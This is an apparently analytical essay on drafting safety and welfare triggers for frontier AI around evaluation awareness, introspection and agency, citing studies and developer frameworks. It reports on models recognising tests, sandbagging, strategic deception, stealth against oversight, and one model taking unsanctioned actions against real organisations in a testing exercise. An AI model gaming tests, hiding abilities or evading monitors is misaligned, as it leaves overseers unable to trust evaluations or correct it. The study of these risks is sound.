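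Anthropic's 43 per cent is closer to what a trigger on use would need, because its scoring rule requires a link between awareness and a choice. For the same reason, it is a poor measure of how often the model is aware, since transcripts scored 2 to 5 include some where the model is aware but the awareness isn't connected to anything it does. cheema objects that the system card leaves the prevalence unclear and gives little or no information about whether awareness made the behaviour better or worse. The second gap is more serious for a trigger, because a model that becomes more careful when it suspects a test and one that becomes less careful could both score 6, but only the first would make a safety test look too favourable.

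### What a low score can still show

A model that fails a situational-awareness test may lack the ability or may be concealing it, which would itself require situational awareness. Some car makers' software passed emissions tests by recognising the laboratory, but those tests measured exhaust fumes. A situational-awareness test measures the same ability that a model would use to distort the result.

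Gemini 3 Pro's results illustrate the problem. In many cases it scored lower than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it did better on tests of AI research. Google concluded that the newer model lacked the required skills. To check for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, the company ran automated searches through the model's transcripts and read some of them by hand. It found several in which the model recognised that its environment was artificial, but no sandbagging. It also rated 99.98 per cent of the reasoning transcripts as comprehensible and 99.85 per cent as informative about the model's output. These checks are good evidence that the model really lacked the skills, as long as its written reasoning reflects how it reached its answers. That is becoming harder to rely on. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the institute's pre-release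 tests indicate a weakening of several properties that make models monitorable.

Even so, developers can draw some conclusions, the safest being a lower bound on the model's ability. Unless the answer has leaked, a model can rarely succeed at a task beyond its ability, so a clear success shows that it has at least that much ability, whatever it did on other attempts. Failure is weaker evidence because a model can fail a task it is able to do. This favours triggers that a model meets by succeeding over triggers that treat failure as proof of safety.

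Experimenters can also change the model's internal state and see whether its behaviour changes. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes such an experiment from the system card for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers identified internal features that had become more prominent during alignment training, including one for "fake or suspicious" content, and suppressed some of them. With that feature suppressed, the model mentioned being tested much less often and misbehaved more. So the model's good behaviour in the original test depended partly on something related to recognising fake content. The features also covered fictional content and machine-generated text, so the experiment does not isolate test awareness as cleanly as a trigger would require.

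The third source of evidence is *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), which compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use at OpenAI. The tests were long tasks in which an agent met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to decide how to respond. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use, though most worries about evaluation awareness predict the opposite. The gap was largest in the models that most often stated a wrong idea of the test's purpose. Telling a model that it was under evaluation did not significantly change its performance, but telling it the purpose of the test shifted performance substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct or false.

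Suppressing evaluation awareness made Sonnet 4.5 look worse, which suggests that ordinary tests had made it look better than it was. The models that Hsu and Arnesen studied, by contrast, looked worse in tests than they were. Both results can be right, because the models and the interventions differ. But a drafter cannot correct for evaluation awareness by subtracting a fixed amount from every safety score, because even the direction of the error varies. The finding about purpose also suggests that asking whether the model knows it is being tested is too coarse, since the result may depend more on what the model believes the test rewards.

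Developers can also make the test more like real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a method in which testers take de-identified conversations from a recent deployment and have the new model respond to the opening of each one. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists deployment simulation alongside monitoring of training and of the company's internal use. Such tests work best for common situations. They are less informative about rare, high-stakes opportunities that no earlier conversation contains, which are the kind of case a trigger on undermining human control is meant to cover.

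Probes are also hard to validate before release, because researchers need data from real use to confirm that a probe detects awareness there, and little or none exists yet for the new model. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists among the limitations of its argument that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

### Google DeepMind's instrumental reasoning levels

The published trigger closest to situational awareness is Google DeepMind's. In February 2025 the company began to look for the point at which a model could work out which steps serve a goal (instrumental reasoning) well enough to undermine human control. Its framework still had two levels for this in the September 2025 edition, and has one in the April 2026 edition.

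| | Level 1 (September 2025) | Level 2 (September 2025) | Tracked level (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational awareness | "ability to work out and use relevant details of its deployment setting" | Enough to matter under monitoring | "ability to discover and use relevant details of its deployment setting" |
| Stealth | "ability to circumvent basic oversight mechanisms" | Enough to matter while people monitor outputs, including scratchpads | Same as Level 1 |
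| Burden of proof | "cannot rule out" | "cannot detect or rule out" | "cannot rule out" |
| Response | Automated monitoring of reasoning "may be applied" in high-stakes internal use | Research into new safeguards | Periodic risk assessments, with safeguards if the company finds the risk unacceptable |

Google DeepMind kept Level 1 almost word for word but made its response firmer. In 2025 it wrote only that it might apply monitoring, whereas it now commits to assessments. The company removed Level 2, which covered models that could undermine control even while people monitored their reasoning, and for which it had no safeguard to offer beyond research. The change log lists the merger of the misalignment domain with the one for AI research, but not the removal of Level 2.

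In the current edition, Google DeepMind defines the higher thresholds for misalignment in terms of AI research. A model reaches one if its use has substantially accelerated AI progress, and the other if it can automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities. These are reasonable signs of a powerful model, but they measure the ability to escape monitoring only indirectly. A model that learned to hide its reasoning without speeding up research would reach neither threshold. For the higher thresholds, but not for the tracked level, Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds that give warning before a model reaches them, and aims to inform governments of serious unmitigated risks.

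Under the framework, if an assessment finds that a model has reached none of the levels, the company deems the model's risk acceptable for further development and deployment. A model that concealed its ability would therefore not undergo the periodic assessments that might later have exposed it.

Google does not state how many of the 11 and 4 challenges Gemini 3 Pro would have needed to solve to show "enough" ability. Under its threat model, to cause severe harm by sabotaging code, research or decisions, a model needs only "basic" situational awareness but stealth at the level of the best humans. On that reasoning, the trigger takes effect only once a model is stealthy enough, so a drafter who wanted early warning from situational awareness would need a separate condition for it.

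The next results came with fewer details. According to the commentary *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google reported gains over Gemini 3 Pro in the area of AI research and misalignment, along with some impressive results, but judged the model too inconsistent to qualify. Consistency is a defensible standard for stealth, because a model that escapes notice 80 per cent of the time at each of five independent steps gets through all five only about 33 per cent of the time. But a single success shows that the ability exists, and neither edition's definition specifies whether the company should count the best attempt or the typical one. Google DeepMind assessed Gemini 4 Argon against the newer level in October 2026, so the Gemini 3 scores are better evidence of how the company applies its tests than of its models' current abilities.

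The two editions also treat propensity, what a model tends to do, in opposite ways. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a "substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google still judged severe harm very unlikely because the model lacked the necessary stealth and situational awareness. Under the April 2026 rules, a model that has both abilities can instead be excused if its propensity is low. This approach relies more on tests of conduct, which such a model is better at recognising. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that awareness of being evaluated had already influenced the results of such tests.

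A trigger on test recognition could avoid part of this problem by changing what counts as evidence. It might read: if a model separates tests from matched real use with an AUROC above 0.8, its developer may no longer cite a low score or good conduct in tests as sufficient proof that the model is below any threshold. The developer would have to add internal evidence or a comparison with real use. Because a model could also underperform when asked to identify tests, a probe that reached the same AUROC should also meet the condition. An outsider with access to the transcripts could check both numbers, and nobody would have to decide what situational awareness is. The cut-off of 0.8 is arbitrary, and the best of the nine models in the earlier benchmark had already passed it, so a developer that adopted this wording would probably have to produce the extra evidence from the start.

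## Introspection as a trigger

Introspection is a relation between a model's internal state and its report on that state, so testers need to know both. Researchers disagree about which relation counts as introspection. Testers can find out whether a model recognises tests, by contrast, without relying on what the model writes about itself.

### Three definitions

The loosest definition of introspection requires only an accurate self-report. A stricter one requires privileged access, meaning the model must report something about itself that an equally informed observer could not work out. Another requires the internal state to cause the report, so that a different state would have led to a different report.

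A model can meet the first definition and fail the other two. Language models have a setting called temperature, which controls how random their word choices are. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) asked four models to write a factual, a neutral or a "crazy" sentence and then judge whether their temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting. If a model writes a crazy sentence at a high temperature and reports that its temperature is high, the report is accurate. But another model could give the same answer after reading the sentence, and the first model would have given it at a low temperature too. In a second experiment, the models judged their own temperature no better than other models did, and no better than chance.

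The two stricter definitions can also give different results. Suppose someone takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The sleeper correctly reports a fever, and the fever caused the report, but anyone else could have read the thermometer. This would count as introspection under the definition in Comsa and Shanahan's *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), which requires accuracy and a causal link. Song and colleagues exclude it by requiring a process more reliable than any that a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. Under a trigger with that wording, a model could stop counting as introspective without changing, if researchers invented a way to read its internal state with less computation.

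### Predicting oneself

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested whether models have privileged access to information about themselves. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, such as what the second character of its answer would be, and trained a second model on the same facts about the first. If the first model relied only on its training examples, the second should have predicted its behaviour equally well. But Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o also predicted its own behaviour better (49.4 per cent) than Llama did (36.6 per cent). Training GPT-4o on more examples of Llama's behaviour didn't close the gap.

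They also looked for indirect evidence of a causal link. After they changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's answers, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 per cent. However, models lost their advantage in predicting themselves on harder questions, which would be more useful to a developer than predicting the second character of a reply. Models could not predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, and Llama was slightly worse than GPT-4o (74.5 against 76.5 per cent) at predicting whether Llama would give in to a user who questioned its answer.

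A model also resembles itself more than any other model does, which could give it an advantage without introspection. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for this with 21 open models, some of which differed only in their random starting values. For pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, they compared the probability a model gave each sentence with its answer when asked about their grammar. If a model were introspecting, its answers should match its own probabilities better than those of a nearly identical model. The models' answers did not, and a second experiment on word prediction gave the same result. The models mostly judged the grammar correctly, so they had understood the question.

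This also tests privileged access, but on models without special training, whereas Binder and colleagues found weak self-prediction until they trained for it. Both findings can therefore be true. A trigger would have to specify whether testers may train the model first, because that could decide whether the model passes. Later evidence has not settled the matter. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies (how they tend to respond), though the ability does not carry over easily between models or tasks. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence for privileged access as mixed.

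### Injecting a thought

Anthropic tested the causal link directly in a study first published in 2025. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded the internal activity that goes with a word such as "bread" and added that pattern to a model's activity while asking whether it detected an injected thought, so the experimenter knew the right answer in every trial. To succeed, the model had to report the injection before mentioning the word, and identify the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic has since superseded, succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials and never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection. Injecting the same patterns during unrelated yes-or-no questions did not make the model say yes more often.

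The 20 per cent applies only to the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network, and to the best injection strength. The model usually missed weak injections, and strong ones made its answers incoherent. When Lindsey asked the model only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, 2 of 50 trials suggested introspection. Wording mattered even more in the open model that *Latent Introspection* (2026) studied. Explaining how a model might access its earlier states raised detection from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. If a trigger specified a detection rate but not the layer, strength and prompt, the developer could determine the result by choosing them.

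Finding no false alarms is also weaker evidence than it sounds. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent, and zero in 30 trials is compatible with a rate of nearly 10 per cent.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layers, Qwen detected 53.9 per cent of injections and Llama 31.7 per cent, with no false alarms in 30 and 50 trials respectively. Qwen named the right concept at most 13.9 per cent of the time and Llama at most 12.9 per cent. Three-quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple". The reports therefore depended causally on whether a concept had been injected, but hardly on which one.

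The controls also showed that Qwen was biased towards answering yes. At many layers, it reported an injection in another model as often as in itself. Even in one of the better settings, it answered 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It detected injected thoughts more often than that, so some of the effect remained, but a trigger based on the raw detection rate would have overstated it.

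*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) tested whether models could tell an injected thought from a strange prompt. In one condition, the researchers changed nothing inside the model but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often called this an injection. When the researchers added "textual manipulation" as a possible answer, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly reported no intervention. The models may therefore have been detecting that something was unusual, whatever its source.

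Singh and colleagues argue that introspection in the strong sense needs more than privileged access. The model must also represent its own states as states, which they call second-order computation. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever internal activity exceeded some level would be accurate and causally linked to the change, but it would not be monitoring itself in this sense. Lindsey includes a similar requirement and says that the study does not demonstrate it directly. Whether a trigger needs to include it depends on the trigger's purpose. The simple rule could serve a developer who wants warning of tampering, but not someone who takes introspection as a sign of a mind.

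Models score much higher on an easier question. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered a model's processing of one sentence out of nine and asked it which one, which removes the bias towards answering yes. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 answered correctly 89.6 per cent of the time when the change was made at the first layer, but 37.7 per cent when it was made at the seventh. Guessing would give 11.1 per cent. A simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity reached 99.1 per cent, and it had reached 98.3 per cent early in the model's training, when the model itself was still guessing. The classifier did better than chance even on a network with random weights. The test shows a causal link between the change and the model's answer. But under the definition that compares the model with an outsider using equal computation,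 the classifier could count against calling this introspection, because it is so accurate and needs so little computation.

*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) offers the most useful template for a trigger. The researchers trained small models to report internal quantities with known values, such as how active a particular neuron was. After ordinary training, the reports were accurate on new text, but when the researchers replaced the neuron's value with another, the reports often did not change to match. The models had learned to infer the value from other signals that usually accompany it, which the researchers call causal bypass. Training on altered values largely fixed this. Tang and colleagues count a report as faithful only if it is right about both natural and altered states. A model that is right only about altered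 states may just be detecting anomalies.

### Why asking the model is not enough

Asking a model about its inner life instead of running these experiments would produce poor evidence, although the answers would be easy to check against a transcript. Models learn from human writing, which is full of people describing their feelings, so a model can produce such descriptions whether or not it has feelings. Companies then train models in how to talk about themselves.

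Suleyman (2026), *A warning about 'model welfare'*, quotes Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which states that questions about the model's moral status and consciousness "remain deeply uncertain". Anthropic uses the document in training, so a Claude model that professes uncertainty may be repeating its developer's position. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*, that model calls its own reports unreliable 97 per cent of the time, on the grounds that it cannot introspect. The model may be right, but if it cannot introspect, it did not learn this by introspection. *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, an essay on an earlier model, concludes that the model seems to have "learned to give approved answers".

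Training can also hide an ability. Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, suspected that models learn to deny having thoughts as they learn to refuse requests. When they suppressed the internal direction associated with refusal in Gemma 3 27B, detection of injected concepts rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3 per cent. A developer who trains a model to deny having thoughts could thus keep it from meeting a self-report trigger without intending to evade the commitment.

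Controlled interventions are better indicators because the tester knows what the model should report, but they do not help with every claim. *Is AI Conscious, and Can It Feel Pain?* (Batat, 2026) describes an experiment that offered models a "relief" button that carried a penalty. The models pressed it at most 4 per cent of the time without intervention, but up to 70.8 per cent after researchers injected a pattern associated with text about pain. The experiment shows that the pattern affects behaviour, but knowing which pattern was injected does not establish whether it hurt or whether a report of suffering would be true.

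*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) notes that its search had found no single measurement with the full set of controls. For a trigger, such a set would include at least these:

- Testers fix the layers, strengths and wording before the trials that count.
- Some trials have an injection, some have none, and in some only the text is odd.
- Reports must be right about natural states as well as altered ones.
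- The same questions about another model, or about absurd experiences, measure the readiness to say yes.
- A second model with the same information tries to predict the first model's state.

The trigger might then read: "If a model identifies a kind of internal state at least 20 percentage points more often than the second model does, and passes the other controls, its developer must investigate the model's reports about that kind of state. Until the model meets these conditions, the developer may not cite such reports as evidence of the model's welfare." The 20-point threshold is arbitrary. For now, the restriction on citing reports would matter more, since the tests cover injected words and neuron values but not contentment. It would stop a developer from offering a model's stated acceptance of its circumstances, which Anthropic reported for Opus 5, as reassurance.

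### Commitments without conditions

Some commitments that might depend on introspection concern safety. Developers could learn about a model's goals by asking it, if they knew that its answers were grounded in its internal state. But a model that could also control that state might deceive the probes developers use to check it. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) had four open models repeat a fixed sentence for up to 50 turns while trying to raise a score. The score came from a probe of their internal activity, and nobody told the models how it worked. The effects were small and inconsistent. In one set of trials, the probe's reading rose whether the score rewarded a rise, rewarded a fall or was random. A developer could write a trigger for control of internal states now, because a model repeating a fixed sentence can't raise the score through its choice of words.

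Proposals about welfare are harder to turn into triggers. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argue that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious or robustly agentic in the near future. They ask companies to acknowledge the issue, start assessing their systems and prepare policies for treating them with appropriate concern. The first two steps apply at once, so they need no trigger. The third leaves each company to decide which findings would require which actions.

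The philosopher Jonathan Birch comes closer to a full trigger in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024). He calls a system a "sentience candidate" when the evidence implies a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough to identify welfare risks and design precautions. Citizens' panels, informed by experts, would decide which precautions are proportionate. The cut-off is vague, but Birch specifies who decides and requires evidence well short of certainty. In *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025), Patrick Butlin and Theodoros Lappas address organisations that might build conscious AI. They would allow such work only if it contributes significantly to understanding consciousness and its implications, and has effective safeguards against suffering. They also ask organisations to progress gradually towards systems more likely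 to be conscious, but set no level of likelihood at which an organisation must stop.

Anthropic has gone beyond proposals. It hired a full-time welfare researcher in 2024 and gave Claude the ability to end abusive chats in August 2025. That November, it promised to preserve the weights of publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, and to interview models before retiring them, but it did not promise to act on their preferences. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* includes a welfare assessment with findings from an outside group, Eleos AI Research. Since November 2026, the company's usage policy has banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models. Elgan (2026) writes in *Is AI conscious?* that the ban applies only in extreme cases and exempts ordinary frustration and model testing.

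| Text | What sets off the obligation | Could someone find that it has happened? |
|---|---|---|
| Long, Sebo and colleagues | Nothing for the first steps; each company's own policy after that | Only if the company writes a condition |
| Birch | A realistic possibility of sentience | Yes, if someone has appointed a body to judge |
| Butlin and Lappas | A plan to build conscious AI | Partly, since it depends on the organisation's aims |
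| Anthropic's promise on weights | The public release of a model | Yes, by anyone |
| Anthropic's ban on cruelty | A user's conduct | Yes, by Anthropic |

Someone can check the conditions of Anthropic's promise and its ban because neither depends on a property of the model. None of these company texts specifies which result of a welfare assessment would require the company to do more. The constitution calls the question of Claude's moral status "live enough to warrant caution", which treats one threshold as met without defining the next.

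### Whether to write one yet

There is a good case against writing such a trigger. Singh and colleagues conclude that current evidence is insufficient to establish that models monitor their own states, and even a perfect test of introspection would not show that a model can suffer. A cut-off chosen now could oblige a company to protect a system with no welfare, or falsely reassure it that a system with welfare needs no protection. Suleyman holds that AI systems are not conscious, and that training a model to think it may be conscious and deserve protection could make it impossible to control, whether or not the belief is true. This danger comes mainly from what developers tell their models, so a drafter could reduce it by placing every duty on the developer and keeping the text out of training. But published text often ends up in training data, and a model could then learn to imitate whatever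 signs earn protection.

Those who would act sooner reply that waiting for a settled theory means never acting. Nobody has one even for human consciousness, yet British law recognises octopuses and crabs as sentient. The uncertainty that makes a cut-off arbitrary also makes it impossible to rule out that an AI has welfare, and a company that waits has in effect chosen a cut-off that no evidence could meet.

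The reply makes a convincing case for acting, but it does not show that introspection should be the trigger. An animal can suffer without being able to report its internal states, and a model could report a neuron's value without feeling anything. A duty to protect a model could instead depend on a declaration by a named panel, which would weigh introspection tests along with other evidence. The panel could review each new model before release and publish its reasons, even if its members disagreed about what introspection is.

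## Agency and autonomy as triggers

Unlike introspection, agency produces results that other people can inspect, such as a repaired program or a completed booking. But the term "agency" covers several abilities, and the most widely used measure, the length of the tasks a model can finish, captures only some of them.

### Four meanings of agency

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan et al., 2023) lists four characteristics that make a system more agentic. Very simple systems can have some of them.

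| Characteristic | Meaning | A simple system that has it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | It acts as if pursuing an objective | A chess program |
| Independence from instruction | It reaches a goal when nobody has specified the steps | A chatbot asked to make a letter friendlier |
| Long-term planning | It makes choices that depend on one another over a long period | Software that schedules a factory's year for a manager to approve |
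| Causal effect on the world | Its actions take effect without a person in between | A thermostat |

A trigger defined only by the word "agentic" could cover a thermostat, or exclude a model that plans a cyber attack but leaves a person to launch it. "Autonomy" is no clearer, since some writers use it to mean independence from instruction and others use it to mean the absence of human approval.

Goal-directedness is the hardest of the four to test, because a model that fails to reach a goal may lack the skill or may not be applying it. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt and colleagues (2025) separated these explanations by measuring a model's skill on the parts of a task, calculating how well it should do on the whole task if it used that skill fully, and comparing this with its actual result. Most models fell short of what their own skills allowed. For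 a trigger, a low score on a long task can therefore be only temporarily reassuring, because better prompting or training could raise it without teaching the model anything new.

### Profiles instead of a label

Since these characteristics vary separately, some researchers grade systems on several dimensions instead of asking whether each one is an agent. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) profile each system by its autonomy, efficacy (how much it can affect its environment), goal complexity and generality. A self-driving taxi scores high on autonomy and physical efficacy but low on generality, while a chatbot without tools has nearly the opposite profile.

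In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) grade only autonomy, using five levels based on the user's role. The user is an operator at level 1, then a collaborator, a consultant, an approver and, at level 5, an observer. They treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, because a company can sell the same model in products that ask permission for every step or for none. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, published in February 2026, applied the levels to products already on sale. It placed chat assistants at levels 1 to 3 and agents that operate a web browser at level 4 or 5.

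The user's role is the easiest indicator of agency to check so far, since an outsider can open the product and see whether it stops for approval. But it is less valid than it looks, because a nominal approver who accepts two hundred actions an hour without reading them is effectively an observer. A drafter could instead count how often users reject or change a proposed action, though a low count could also mean that the agent is good.

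To use a profile as a trigger, someone still has to set a cut-off for each characteristic and decide whether a system must pass all of them or any one. Adding the grades together could give a very general chatbot with no tools the same total as a narrow program that controls a power station. The main advantage of a profile is that different grades can call for different duties, such as limits on permissions for a system with large effects and closer monitoring for one that works unsupervised.

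### METR's time horizon

METR measures autonomy by the length of the tasks a model can complete, meaning the time a skilled person needs for them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, using 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take people from a few seconds to many hours. METR paid people with relevant expertise to attempt the tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful times, so that one very slow worker would not distort the figure. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours.) Researchers estimated the length of tasks that nobody had finished.

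Models then attempt the same tasks several times, and METR fits a curve to their successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *t* is the task length, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon *h* is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

Suppose a model completes 77 per cent of 15-minute tasks, 50 per cent of one-hour tasks and 23 per cent of four-hour tasks (the numbers are invented). The curve that fits these rates has *h* = 1 hour and β = 0.6. On the same curve, the model reaches 80 per cent only on tasks of about 12 minutes. A drafter who writes "a time horizon of one hour" has therefore also chosen a success rate, and the right rate depends on the danger. If a model succeeds half the time, someone who can make three independent attempts has an 87.5 per cent chance of at least one success. A model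 that must sabotage something unnoticed may get only one attempt.

In March 2025 METR put the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 50 minutes and found that the figure for leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In February 2026 its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 14.5 hours. Anthropic has since released successors to both models. In November 2026, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development.

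The estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95 per cent confidence interval of 6 to 98 hours. METR had enlarged its set to 228 tasks the month before, but the model completed so many of them that few were left to show where it began to fail. When a model completes nearly every task, one more failure can change the estimate a lot. If a model fails one of 20 eight-hour tasks and β is still 0.6, the curve puts its horizon at 240 hours. If it fails two, the horizon drops to 101 hours.

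Longer tasks would help, but each attempt at a month-long task takes a month of an expert's time, and METR needs several attempts. So a cut-off well above the range of the tasks can't be checked, and the leading models have probably already passed one within the range. Even in February 2026, an eight-hour cut-off would have been hard to apply because it fell inside the confidence interval for Opus 4.6.

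### What the time horizon leaves out

A 14-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person about 14 hours, or two working days, though the model may finish them in minutes. It doesn't mean that the model could replace an employee for that long, because the tasks are self-contained and a program can usually mark the result. In August 2025, METR tested how much the marking matters, using 18 real software tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code passed the automatic tests 38 per cent of the time, but none of it was ready for a project to adopt without changes. Newer models write much better code, but the experiment shows that a horizon depends on who or what judges success.

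Most importantly, the horizon doesn't measure whether a model sets its own goals, because a tester sets the goal in every task. It does measure long-term planning and some independence from instruction, but a model with a one-year horizon might do nothing until asked.

Drafters can avoid deciding whether a model has its own goals in the philosophical sense, because a model can do harm while pursuing a goal that somebody gave it. When Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions against real organisations in the UK AI Security Institute's exercise, the testers had set the final goal, but the model chose the intermediate ones.

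Testers could measure this separately by giving an agent a vague brief, wide permissions and spare time, then counting the consequential actions that nobody requested and the brief did not need. Two reviewers, working independently, would have to agree on which actions the brief covered. As with any test of what a model tends to do, the model may recognise the test and behave differently. Even so, the count would be closer to what people fear from "autonomous AI" than a score on another task with a known answer. OpenAI's "long-range autonomy" category has the same ambiguity, since the phrase could refer to the length of the task or to the absence of instructions.

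### From replication threshold to checkpoint

Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, had an unusually exact trigger for autonomous replication, a model's ability to acquire resources and run copies of itself without human help. The policy listed tasks, such as writing a simple computer worm that uses a language model, and set the threshold at an aggregate success rate of 50 per cent. A model that reached that rate would need the company's next level of security and deployment safeguards.

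The trigger stayed exact for about a year. In October 2024 the company reviewed its own compliance and found that it had replaced the autonomy tasks in its policy, which it now called "placeholder tasks", with different ones, according to its log of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). It conceded that the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first, but considered the new tasks a stronger test of the intended level, which was work that takes an expert two to eight hours. Some evaluations had also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model write out its reasoning or taking the best of several attempts. The company judged that the lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that its policies needed more flexibility.

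The second version of the policy, published the same day, replaced the threshold with a "checkpoint", the ability to do a wide range of two- to eight-hour software tasks. Reaching it would prompt more evaluation and faster preparation of stronger safeguards, but would not automatically require them, as reaching the threshold had. Anthropic reasoned that this level of autonomy was a step toward the systems it feared, which might greatly accelerate AI research, or earn money and use it to run copies of themselves that nobody could easily shut down. It wrote a separate threshold for AI research.

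The reason is sound but limited. Finishing a day's programming is useful to customers and is not a catastrophe, so a trigger requiring costly safeguards for it would have been checkable but poorly matched to the danger. But when Anthropic removed the 2023 indicator, it also removed the obligation, and it did not write a new threshold for the second feared outcome, models that fund and copy themselves, though that concern was real. Its current policy has rows for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems and automated research, but none for replication.

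### "Moderate capacity"

The closest successor is a threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) for "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". A system meets the threshold if people rely on it heavily, it has "extensive access to sensitive assets", and it has "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the system could carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

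The threshold is worded cautiously. The sabotage need only be "plausible", and the test is whether the system could do it "if directed toward this goal", so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by arguing that its model is not inclined to sabotage. Google DeepMind's framework does allow that argument. The response in Anthropic's policy is less strict than the threshold. The policy says developers across the industry "should make a strong argument" that their systems will not commit such sabotage. Anthropic expects to meet that standard but does not guarantee it. It plans to describe its systems' capabilities, propensities, monitoring and overall risk in regular Risk Reports.

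The policy doesn't specify how much capacity is "moderate". Anthropic writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a system has passed a threshold. Since a system must meet every condition to pass this threshold, a developer can show that it falls below by disproving any one of them, and some are much easier to disprove than others.

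Access is the easiest to check, because a company's records show whether a model can change training code, read its own safety tests or reach the weights of its successor. A model that can do none of these things and has no other sensitive access does not meet the threshold, however capable it is. Lack of access is also the evidence that a leading developer is least likely to have, because such access is what makes a model useful inside the company.

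If a developer could show that its model lacked autonomy, the result would be fairly easy to believe, because developers sell autonomy and work hard to elicit it. A model that still failed at long tasks after that effort probably could not do them. But time horizons on software tasks are measured in days of human work, so no leading developer could plausibly claim that its model lacks autonomy in software.

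A failed test proves least for subterfuge, because a model good at subterfuge could fail on purpose. A better test would be to train a copy of the model to commit sabotage, reward it when the company's monitors miss the attempt, and see how often it succeeds. If the copy still fails, lack of ability is the more likely explanation, although a capable model might also resist the training. The policy warns that AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing".

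The same policy also has an autonomy trigger that is easier to check. Risk Reports must cover any internal model that Anthropic is deploying for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". Staff can establish whether this condition is met without measuring agency, because it depends on what the company does with the model. People could still dispute the adjectives, since a project with one human approval a week is arguably not "fully" autonomous.

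### The precursor traits in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress in September 2026, but it has not become law. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) gives the bill's two definitions of superintelligence: a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, also covered a system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the relevant abilities. That phrase addresses elicitation, because a developer could not rely on a poor score that a little extra work would raise.

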